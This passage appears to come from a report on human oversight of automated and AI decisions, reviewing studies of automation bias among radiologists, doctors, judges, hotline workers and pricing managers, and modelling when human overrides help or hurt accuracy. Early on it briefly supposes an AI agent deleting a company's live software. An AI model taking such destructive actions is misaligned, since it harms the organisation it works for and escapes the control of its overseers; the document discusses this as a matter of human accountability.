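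This is a good reason to expect a captain to answer questions, and perhaps to accept legal liability, but a poor reason to conclude that the captain did something morally wrong, because agreeing to answer for an outcome does not give anyone the power to change it. The argument also depends on the person having a real choice. A general can decline to deploy a weapon, but a triage nurse whose hospital introduces a new program may be able to avoid responsibility for it only by resigning. Finally, one person's acceptance of responsibility does not release everyone else, so a manufacturer can still be responsible for a misleading warning when the captain is responsible for the flight.

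### Workers who answer for AI agents

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, apply both lines of thought to AI agents. They argue that many people contribute to what an agent does, that it acts too fast for anyone to intercept, and that the law assumes a sequence of human decisions. But they maintain that people still made the decisions that mattered. If an agent deletes a company's live software, people set its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. Blaming the agent's "autonomous" behaviour makes those choices harder to see.

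Medsker and Virmani also point to the workers who make such systems look reliable. These include data annotators, content moderators and junior operators on short-term contracts, who correct errors that customers never learn about. Calling the systems autonomous hides this work, yet the workers can face liability when something goes wrong.

For example, suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests and gets 50 wrong, and a contractor who must approve each result corrects 45 of the errors. Customers see an agent that is right 99.5 per cent of the time, although it would be right only 95 per cent of the time on its own. Because the contractor approved the five remaining errors, the company's records link the contractor to every failure, while the 45 corrections count as the agent's successes. A manager who trusts the higher figure might also give the contractor more requests to check in the same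 time, which would let more errors through.

Nobody yet knows how often companies penalise workers who approve AI agents' actions. These workers may well be easier to blame than pilots, who have professional standing and whose accidents receive long public investigations. The pilots of Flight 447 also had the support of a union, SNPL, which in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) welcomed the conviction of the two companies. A contractor whose agency ends the assignment after one bad approval may never find out who gave the AI agent permission to delete files.

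## How often people catch the system's errors

Whether an operator deserves blame for missing an error depends partly on how often other people would have caught it, and so does the case for the override as a safeguard. Researchers usually study this by showing people outputs that the researchers know to be wrong.

People detect errors only to the extent that they reject wrong outputs more often than right ones. The share of wrong outputs they reject can mislead on its own, because someone who rejected half of all outputs at random would also reject about half of the wrong ones without noticing any errors.

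### Radiologists with a wrong suggestion

The best-known medical experiment is reported in *Automation bias in mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023). According to Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

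| Radiologists | Right category after a right suggestion | Right category after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists abandoned roughly 20 per cent of the right suggestions and replaced roughly 20 per cent of the wrong ones with the right category. The very experienced ones could clearly tell right suggestions from wrong ones to some extent, as they abandoned about 18 per cent of the right suggestions and corrected 46 per cent of the wrong ones, but that still left more than half of the wrong suggestions uncorrected.

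No patient depended on these ratings, and 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make. Radiologists in a clinic would see fewer wrong suggestions, but they wouldn't necessarily catch a larger share of them, because rare errors give people less reason to check. AI can improve screening despite such errors. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, in which two people read each image.

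A missing prompt can mislead readers too. In a 2026 study by Taib and colleagues, which Sánchez also describes, ten British screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. These were omission errors, and image difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop, because the readers examined the same images both times. But the study had few readers, and the researchers deliberately chose a set of cases with many AI errors.

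### Doctors using language models

Language models give physicians written diagnoses and advice, which may sound more certain than they are. A randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, tested how errors in this advice affect physicians' reasoning. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult a model's suggestions when they wished. One group saw the suggestions unaltered. The other group saw suggestions with clinically significant errors planted in three of the cases, and reasoned less accurately. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group. The course did not prevent the errors from impairing physicians' reasoning, but it might have reduced the effect.

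Practice in the task itself may protect doctors better. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Ten residents were early in their training, and ten were advanced and had completed a rotation in breast radiology. They read reports, not images, and each report came with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk and a short interpretation. Each resident saw one of two versions of each case, with either a reasonable estimate or a wrong one.

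Early-stage residents recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or another scan, in 77.3 per cent of cases when given a reasonable estimate and 45.3 per cent when given a wrong one. The rate for advanced residents barely changed, at 90.7 and 89.3 per cent. In the cancer cases, early-stage residents' accuracy fell from 92 to 48 per cent, although each figure is based on only 25 answers.

The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. Among advanced residents, the median was 5 for reasonable estimates and 1 for wrong ones. Among early-stage residents, the medians were 4 and 3, so they seem to have had some doubts about the wrong estimates but not acted on those doubts often enough.

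The advanced residents did much better than the very experienced radiologists in the earlier experiment, probably because the residents' task made errors easier to see. The reports described the findings in words, and half of the wrong estimates were at least 41 percentage points away from the reasonable ones. The radiologists reading mammograms had to find the contradiction in the image itself.

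### When agreement is not bias

A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) allowed for this by showing doctors an AI assistant's suggestions in only a randomly chosen portion of consultations. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose conditions were hard to diagnose. The assistant followed every conversation and produced possible diagnoses, even when the doctors couldn't see them.

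When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong and visible, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8 per cent of the time. On its own, that figure looks like severe automation bias. But when the suggestion was wrong and hidden, the doctor's diagnosis still matched it 38.8 per cent of the time. The same symptoms could mislead both of them, and the assistant had only the answers to the doctor's own questions to work from. The effect of seeing the suggestion is the difference between the two rates:

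effect of seeing it = agreement when shown − agreement when hidden.

The gap here is 17 percentage points, but the sample was small enough that even this could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). Overall, the doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three more often with the assistant (74.6 per cent of consultations) than without it (62.3 per cent). The paper lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, among its affiliations.

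Doctors may also follow bad advice whoever gives it. In a 2021 experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. The advice reduced both groups' accuracy by a similar amount. Part of automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to accept advice when unsure.

High agreement in real workplaces is hard to interpret for the same reasons. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) discusses RisCanvi, a program that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagreed with it 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the prisoners it classed as high-risk reoffended.

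The officials may well be rubber-stamping the ratings, but the 18 per cent describes only the high-risk prisoners. Most of the officials' agreement may have been about the other prisoners, whom the program could rate correctly far more often. A second person must also validate any change to a rating, which could discourage officials from disagreeing even when they notice errors. Sánchez makes the same point about doctors. If they almost never override a system, they may be accepting its output uncritically, but it is also possible that the system is accurate, the cases are easy or their workflow gives them no chance to disagree.

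### Judging before seeing the answer

RisCanvi's users see its rating first and then confirm or change it. Agudo and colleagues suspected that this order anchors people to the program's rating, and tested whether people would do better if they had to judge each case before seeing the rating.

In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases. The seven witness statements in each case pointed either all to guilt or all to innocence. A supposed AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its ratings fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement before seeing the rating. Participants could choose a high, medium or low probability of guilt.

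In the third case, 66.2 per cent of the people who judged first gave the right answer, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who had already seen the wrong rating. But when the people who had judged first then saw the rating and had to confirm or change it, only 43.2 per cent chose the right answer, compared with 34.2 per cent at the same step in the group that had seen the rating from the start. This last difference could easily be due to chance.

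When asked to confirm or change the wrong rating, only 25 of the 150 people accepted it and 58 gave the right answer, so the other 67 chose "medium". Many of those 67 probably noticed the conflict and compromised.

Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 Spanish speakers, nine clearer cases and a scale from 0 to 100 for people's own judgements. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI indicated guilt, people who had seen its rating put the probability of guilt at 28 on average, compared with 18 among those who had not yet seen it. When the statements pointed to guilt but the AI indicated innocence, the averages were 71 and 80. Wrong ratings shifted opinions by about ten points but did not reverse them. When people confirmed or changed the AI's rating, about 30 per cent of each group got all three wrongly rated cases right.

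The participants were not officials, and their answers did not affect whether anyone went to prison. The paper also cites experiments by Green and Chen and by Buçinca and colleagues in which people who judged first did make better decisions with the system's help, so the order may matter more in some tasks than in others.

### When a correction takes more work

People may also let a suspicious output pass because correcting it takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers. Each worker checked ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, with the original table on the same screen. Some workers only had to mark wrong figures, while others also had to correct them.

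Workers who had to enter the correct figure made fewer corrections, apparently because of the extra work. They let more errors through but also changed fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy was 68 per cent with the extra step and 66 per cent without it, and this gap disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between the workers.

That balance might not hold elsewhere. Four of the last seven figures, which were the ones Beck and colleagues scored, were wrong. In a workplace where the system rarely errs, the extra step could mostly prevent mistaken corrections, but a single missed error might do much more harm than a wrong emissions figure.

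How often workers caught errors depended far more on the kind of error than on the extra step. Workers caught 82 per cent of errors with wrong digits and about 77 per cent of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. Anyone could find these by comparing the figure with the table. Workers caught only 31 per cent of the errors that required them to understand the rules for which emissions count, although a summary of the rules was at the bottom of every screen. In one table the AI's figure was right, but workers needed to know about two ways of counting emissions from electricity to see why, and only 21 per cent judged it correctly.

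A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference. It also did not matter whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, which suggests that a short run of good or bad results does not always determine how much people trust a system. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of the workers about AI at least a week before the task. Those with a less favourable view of it were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures.

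### Call workers who overrode faulty scores

The best evidence that people can catch a system's errors comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county investigates. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scored each report from 1 to 20, according to the risk that the child would later be removed from home or be the subject of another report. If the predicted risk of removal was in the highest range, the program labelled the investigation "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

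A software fault gave the program wrong inputs for some families, often zeros in place of real records, so some of the scores it showed were wrong. The county discovered the fault only later. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

The workers were good at catching cases that the program had scored too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, but around 30 per cent of the others. If a report should have carried the "mandatory" label, they were about equally likely to investigate it however low the displayed score was.

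Later events supported their judgement. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether the family needs services. In the same range of scores, more than half of the underestimated cases that the county investigated led to services, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

They were less successful when the program had scored a case too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all the reports it labelled "mandatory", and 57 per cent of those it labelled that way by mistake. Needing a supervisor's approval may have stopped them from declining more. Not all the investigations of mislabelled reports were errors, because most wrong scores were close to the right ones and the score covers only some of the reasons to investigate.

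The workers resisted many of the program's mistakes even though they followed it to some extent. Before they had the program, they investigated 58 per cent of the reports that it would have labelled "mandatory". Afterwards they investigated 71 per cent of such reports, while the share of all reports that they investigated stayed at about 45 per cent.

This evidence has limits too. The faulty scores were not assigned at random, and the recalculated score is only a prediction. Some records had also changed by the time De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores, so not every difference between the two scores came from the fault.

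### Judges with risk scores

Many American courts give judges a program's estimate of whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on these estimates and found little sign that judges rely on them too heavily. In one experiment, people changed their own predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing the program's. In Virginia, the influence of a program's sentencing recommendations declined over time, whereas growing automation bias would have increased it.

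The review gives particular weight to the first randomised field trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from 1,891 cases. A program called the Public Safety Assessment recommended either cash bail or release on a signature, and chance determined whether the judge saw it.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
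|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched it | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge set cash bail when the program recommended it | 43% | 52% |

In most of the cases where the judge agreed with the recommendation, the judge would have made the same decision without it, as the doctors would have with their simulated patients. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by less than six percentage points and made no significant difference to how often the judge wrongly predicted which defendants would miss court or commit a new crime if released on a signature.

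This null result counts against the idea that judges follow programs blindly, but it is weak evidence that they notice errors. A judge who gave the recommendations little weight would avoid most of their mistakes without recognising any of them, and would also ignore good recommendations. The trial also cannot identify every wrong recommendation, because when the judge sets cash bail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released on a signature. The judge's overrides would be the most direct evidence of noticing errors, but they were not consistently right.

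Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that good studies cover only a few programs, nearly all in the United States. They also selected studies through targeted searches, so they may have missed some.

Operators may be better at noticing some kinds of error than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts, where people had miscalculated some recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. The call workers instead corrected scores that were too low more often than scores that were too high, perhaps because they feared overlooking a child in danger more than ordering an unnecessary visit.

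### What helps people notice an error

The call workers had information that the fault had not affected. They heard the call or read its details, and could look up the family's history in the county's records, which were still correct when the program received zeros. Similarly, the triage nurse at the bedside can see signs of bleeding that the program has no data on. Radiologists who check an AI's reading of a mammogram usually have only the same image.

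Having independent information does not ensure that people catch a system's errors. The people in the mock trials had read every witness statement before deciding anything, and the statements clearly supported one verdict, but a wrong rating still influenced them.

Expertise helps people judge whether the system or their own reading of the evidence is more likely to be wrong. In both breast-imaging experiments, more experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong suggestions. The call workers had learned to make these decisions before the program existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well. If not, the hotline's results could worsen as experienced workers leave, even if the program stayed the same. Bainbridge had the same concern about plant operators who had never run a plant by hand.

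Errors are easier to catch when checking takes less skill than doing the task. A worker can compare a number with a table in seconds, but a doctor may have to work through the whole case again to check a diagnosis. Sánchez suggests this could explain why AI helps doctors more when it marks a spot on an image than when it offers a conclusion, although nobody has tested the idea directly. The suggestions in the mammogram experiment were conclusions about the whole image and gave the radiologists no particular place to look.

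The evidence on workload is less direct. In the emissions experiment, people who spent longer on the task missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. They chose their own pace, so the slower workers may have been more careful people. Beck and colleagues cite other research in which people stuck more closely to an AI's first suggestion when they had little time. The call workers had time to open the records, which may partly explain why they did so well.

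Real stakes could also have made the call workers more careful, since a wrong decision might leave a child in danger. Participants in an experiment lose little if they are wrong, and even the emissions workers stood to lose only a small bonus. But experimenters plant many errors, which could keep participants more alert than people whose system almost always works. Simulations could therefore make people look worse or better at catching errors than they are at work.

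Nobody can yet say which of these conditions matters most. The hotline and the mammogram experiment differed in nearly all of them, and only the emissions experiment changed the stakes and nothing else, using a bonus of 75 pence. The studies suggest that no single catch rate applies to every "human in the loop". In these experiments, the share of wrong outputs that people corrected ranged from about 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists to 89 per cent among advanced residents with written reports.

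Even a well-placed expert cannot see some errors, because they appear only across many cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program called the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez describes an independent check of 38,455 hospital stays, which found that the program missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors saw one alert at a time and had no way to count the patients who never triggered one.

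Another program, which selected patients for extra care, used past spending on a patient as a measure of illness. Less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. A nurse who reviewed one patient's score would have had little reason to question it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in 2019 by comparing the scores of 49,618 patients with how ill they were.

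## Whether overriding improves results

An operator who catches many of a system's errors can still make its results worse, because they may also change outputs that were right. Suppose a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The operator turns a share *h* of its wrong outputs into right ones, and a share *f* of its right outputs into wrong ones. Overriding then changes accuracy by

change in accuracy = *e* × *h* − (1 − *e*) × *f*.

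In a hypothetical example, a triage program sorts 1,000 patients into two groups, urgent and non-urgent, and puts 100 of them in the wrong group. A nurse moves 40 of those 100 to the right group (*h* = 40%), but also moves 45 of the other 900 to the wrong one (*f* = 5%). This leaves 105 patients in the wrong group instead of 100. Overriding a yes-or-no decision improves accuracy only if the operator is right in more than half of the overrides, and the nurse was right in 40 of 85.

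The gains and losses cancel out when *f* = *e* × *h* / (1 − *e*). The table gives this break-even point for a nurse who corrects 40 per cent of the program's errors.

| Program's error rate | Errors per 1,000 patients | Errors the nurse corrects | Break-even *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 10.0% |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 0.8% |

As the program becomes more accurate, the nurse has fewer errors to correct and more correct rankings to change by mistake. At an error rate of 2 per cent, a nurse who wrongly changes one correct ranking in a hundred already does more harm than good. The rate of wrong changes at which overriding becomes harmful is probably even lower, since operators tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

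The equation also implies that an operator's overrides improve results only while the system's error rate, *e*, is greater than *f* / (*h* + *f*). In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5 per cent of the AI's wrong suggestions and abandoned 17.7 per cent of the right ones, so their changes would help only if the AI was wrong more than 28 per cent of the time. It was wrong on 30 per cent of the test images, and they beat it by about one percentage point. At the same rates, they would have made a system that was wrong 10 per cent of the time about 11 points less accurate, although they might have followed a better system more closely.

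Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If the nurse's 40 corrections and 45 mistakes all moved patients up to the urgent group, the nurse spared 40 people a dangerous wait and caused 45 unnecessary early examinations, which many hospitals would accept. If the 45 mistakes instead moved urgent patients down, the override would be dangerous even though the totals are the same. A hospital can account for this by multiplying the first term of the equation by the harm that a correction prevents, and the second by the harm that a mistake causes.

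### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured whether 62 bail judges in a large American city improved on a program's recommendations. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ended. The program scored these risks from 1 to 6 and recommended release or detention. Between October 2016 and March 2020, the judges overrode it in 18 per cent of 37,855 cases. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining.

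A strict judge will release fewer people who go on to commit misconduct, but this does not show that the judge is good at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the program at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores.

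The judge had detained some of those low-scoring defendants, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues could estimate this because cases reached judges more or less at random within a shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and the misconduct rate among the people they released was close to what it would have been for the whole group. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent. Repeating this for a range of risk scores gave them the program's expected misconduct rate at every release rate the judges had chosen.

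An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the program, and the remaining 10 per cent did better. On average, overriding raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have done by choosing at random whom to release, though the true share could plausibly be as low as 40 per cent.

The comparison with random release is based on the rate of misconduct among released defendants. That rate was 15.9 per cent for the people the judges released, and would have been an estimated 14.7 per cent if the court had released everyone. Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total, about 147 cases per 1,000 defendants instead of 132, because the judges kept 17 per cent of defendants in jail.

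When Angelova and colleagues weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the program. This weighting allows for good reasons that a simple count of misconduct misses, such as worrying more about violence than about missed court dates. Concern for racial fairness does not explain the result, because the judges who produced smaller racial disparities than the program, about a third of them, tended to be the more accurate ones. Luck was not the main explanation, since a judge's results in the first half of the period helped to predict their results in the second.

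The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, much like a triage nurse working from a screen in another room. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. The report did contain facts that the program ignored, including a description of the charges and any signs of mental illness. Still, judges who question defendants at length might do better than these judges did.

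### Discounts at Zalando and Zara

Companies can test overrides more directly than courts can, by blocking some at random and comparing profits. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer where three of the four authors worked.

Zalando's program sets a discount of up to 70 per cent for each product in each country. Category managers, who follow fashion trends that the sales data may not yet show, can override it with a larger discount. Their overrides covered about 7 per cent of daily prices but 15 per cent of revenue. In both experiments, Zalando kept applying the managers' discounts to some products and blocked them for others. The table shows how blocking the discounts affected the products whose prices the managers wanted to change.

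| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Products included | About 33,000 in 12 countries | About 650,000 in 8 countries |
| Overrides blocked | Only those that a forecast ranked in the worse half | All, whatever their forecast quality |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Prices | Up 30% | Up 14% |
| Revenue | Down 60% | Down 38% |
| Profit | Up 237% | No significant change |

The rise in profit in the first experiment looks very large partly because these products had earned little before. Zalando had chosen overrides that were likely to be bad, to limit the commercial risk of the test. The second experiment gives a fairer picture of overriding as a whole, but its average combines different results for good and bad overrides. Blocking the overrides that the forecast ranked in the better half reduced profit, while blocking the worse half seemed to raise it, though that increase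 was not statistically significant.

The forecast compared the profit margin expected at the program's price with the margin expected at the manager's price. Zalando could therefore predict, before an override took effect, whether it was likely to lose money. A company that can make such predictions can allow some overrides and block others.

One likely reason for the bad overrides is that managers set the same discount in every country, while the program could charge more where demand was stronger. Blocking the overrides made prices differ more between countries. But the experiments lasted only about two weeks, and managers often cut prices to avoid having unsold clothes at the end of a season. If higher prices left Zalando with more stock to clear later, the measured profits may overstate the program's advantage.

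According to IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations*, the fashion chain Zara tested a program that recommended prices for clearance sales, and managers who followed it in the pilot increased revenue by almost 6 per cent. After Zara introduced it worldwide, managers ignored the recommendations, sometimes more than half the time. They often cut prices when the program advised leaving them unchanged. Felipe Caro and Anna Saez de Tejada Cuenca studied seven clearance campaigns and found that managers who departed more often from the advice earned less revenue.

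That correlation does not prove that overriding caused the loss, because managers with stock that was hard to sell may have had more reason to depart from the advice. The program also aimed for the highest revenue by the end of the sale, whereas managers tried to sell everything quickly because their weekly reports showed how much stock was left. Some overrides that look like mistakes may have been sensible attempts to meet the target managers thought their employer would judge them by.

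### Missing the largest errors

Letting people override a system could be worthwhile, even if they make many small mistakes, if they also prevent its worst errors. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this with 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students. Participants predicted the percentile ranks of 20 American high-school students on a maths test, the same task that Dietvorst and colleagues had used. Before each block of five predictions, they chose whether to receive recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that both sources were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and the researchers had selected cases where the two recommendations differed by no more than two percentiles.

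For 108 participants, the recommendation they received became their prediction. The other 184 could change it as much as they liked. 40 per cent of the time, the researchers gave this second group the source they had not chosen, to test whether people supervise a source better when they have chosen it. Choosing the source made no clear difference. Participants did not learn during the experiment how accurate the predictions were.

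People who could not change the recommendations chose the model 66 per cent of the time, and the option to adjust raised this by 7 percentage points. People who could adjust also became more confident in the predictions they submitted (48 out of 100, compared with 41), but their predictions were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4. Greater use of the model can make up for such a loss when people would otherwise rely on much poorer forecasts, but here the human recommendations were as accurate as the model's.

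The participants changed 63 per cent of the recommendations, but they changed the wrong ones. A quarter of the recommendations were at least 26 percentiles from the student's real result, and Sele and Chugunova classed these as large errors.

| | Smaller errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations that participants changed | 64% | 60% |
| Average size of a change | 11.3 percentiles | 9.6 percentiles |

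The reason may be that participants saw only the facts that the model had already used. A large error probably meant that a student had done much better or worse than their profile suggested, and nothing in the profile would reveal that. Someone who knew the student might have corrected it. The experiment is therefore good evidence against expecting people to catch a model's large errors when they have no information that the model lacks, but weaker evidence about teachers or nurses who have such information. Participants still favoured supervision, giving an average answer of 75 when asked how often a person should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

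### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, covers more kinds of decision than bail, clothing and maths scores. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most resembled an automated system that a person can override.

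Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23). The first comparison matters most to an organisation that has to keep a person in charge, while one that is free to automate the decision also needs to know whether the person adds anything to the AI.

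When people alone did better than the AI alone, combining them gave better results than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than leaving the decision to the AI (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
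|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the bird task, the AI was wrong 27 per cent of the time and people improved on it by 17 percentage points, so they corrected at least 63 per cent of its errors. On the review task, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. The bird result also shows that people can improve on an AI that gets most cases right.

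The average loss may have depended on which studies the analysis included. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. A larger, newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found the loss again. It used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without the most unusual experiments).

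The 2026 analysis combines tasks as different as diagnosis and creative writing, and measures as different as speed and accuracy, so its averages are a poor guide to any one workplace. Many of its experiments also involved working with an AI in ways other than accepting or overriding its decision. The agents may have made mistakes, although checks on samples of 30 papers at each stage found few. Still, the two analyses reach the same conclusion from almost entirely different studies. If people mainly add value where they are better than the AI, overriding will do harm in more tasks as AI improves, unless people have information that the AI lacks.

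Overriding is only one way to combine two judgements. In the 2026 analysis, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other differences between the experiments could explain this. Another way is to pool independent answers, so that one person's doubts can't overturn a right answer on their own. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research in which groups of human diagnosticians became more accurate when they added even one AI model, because people and AI tended to make different mistakes. The research used written cases, not real patients.

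### Why operators keep overriding badly

The better bail judges had no more experience than the others. They also overrode the program about as often and for defendants with similar records. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, which was the only clear difference in background.

The judges differed in how well they used information that the program did not have. Angelova and colleagues tested this by building a second program that predicted the judges' decisions from the facts available to the original one. The better judges outperformed this imitation of themselves, which suggests that they drew on something useful outside those facts. The weaker judges did worse than their imitation, so whatever else they considered seems to have made their decisions less accurate.

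For example, the weaker judges gave too much weight to an address in another state, which does little to predict misconduct, and too little to warnings in the report that predict it better. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges considered mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. After the weaker judges heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they also became less willing to release unrelated defendants. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows their release rate falling by about 12 percentage points within two work periods. The better judges did not react this way.

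Extra information helps operators only if they know how much weight to give it. A triage nurse may be right to move a patient up the queue because of clammy skin but wrong to do so because another patient with the same complaint died last week, even though both overrides could feel like clinical intuition.

Operators also rarely find out what would have happened if they had followed the system. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan analysed this problem mathematically in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), using the example of a doctor who supervises a machine that recommends whether to carry out a biopsy. If the doctor does the biopsy, the result shows whether the machine was right. If not, there is no result, and the doctor's opinion of the machine stays the same. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

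Suppose the machine recommends biopsies for 100 patients. The doctor agrees in 60 cases and finds 25 cancers, but dismisses the other 40 recommendations, and five of those patients have cancer. The doctor knows that 35 of the biopsies were unnecessary. But all 40 overrides seem correct to the doctor, because the five cancers that would count in the machine's favour stay hidden, perhaps until the patients fall ill and go to another hospital.

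In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, a doctor may never learn whether the machine is better, and may keep overruling it regularly without ever ignoring it completely. The doctor may also wrongly conclude that the machine is better. Both failures can happen even when the doctor reasons sensibly from the results they see, so frequent overriding does not prove algorithm aversion.

The bail judges lacked the same feedback about the defendants they detained. Clothing managers see how many coats sold at the price they chose, but not how many would have sold at the program's price. Zalando could measure the difference only by blocking overrides for some products and not others, which it did without telling the managers. At Zara, clearer feedback about revenue changed managers' behaviour. According to IESE Insight, it had the strongest effect on those who had overridden the program most.

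### When refusing a recommendation is costly

Operators can also override too rarely because a recommendation changes what happens to them if they are wrong. A judge who releases a dangerous defendant is easier to criticise if a program advised against it. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a recommendation as a default that carries a personal penalty for the operator who rejects it.

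Let *a* be the harm of jailing someone who would have behaved well, and *b* the harm of releasing someone who commits misconduct. A judge who cares only about these harms should release a defendant if the probability of misconduct is at most

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

If *b* is four times *a*, the limit is 20 per cent. Now suppose the program recommends detention, and the judge expects an extra penalty *d*, such as hostile press coverage, if a released defendant commits misconduct. The limit falls to

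*a* / (*a* + *b* + *d*).

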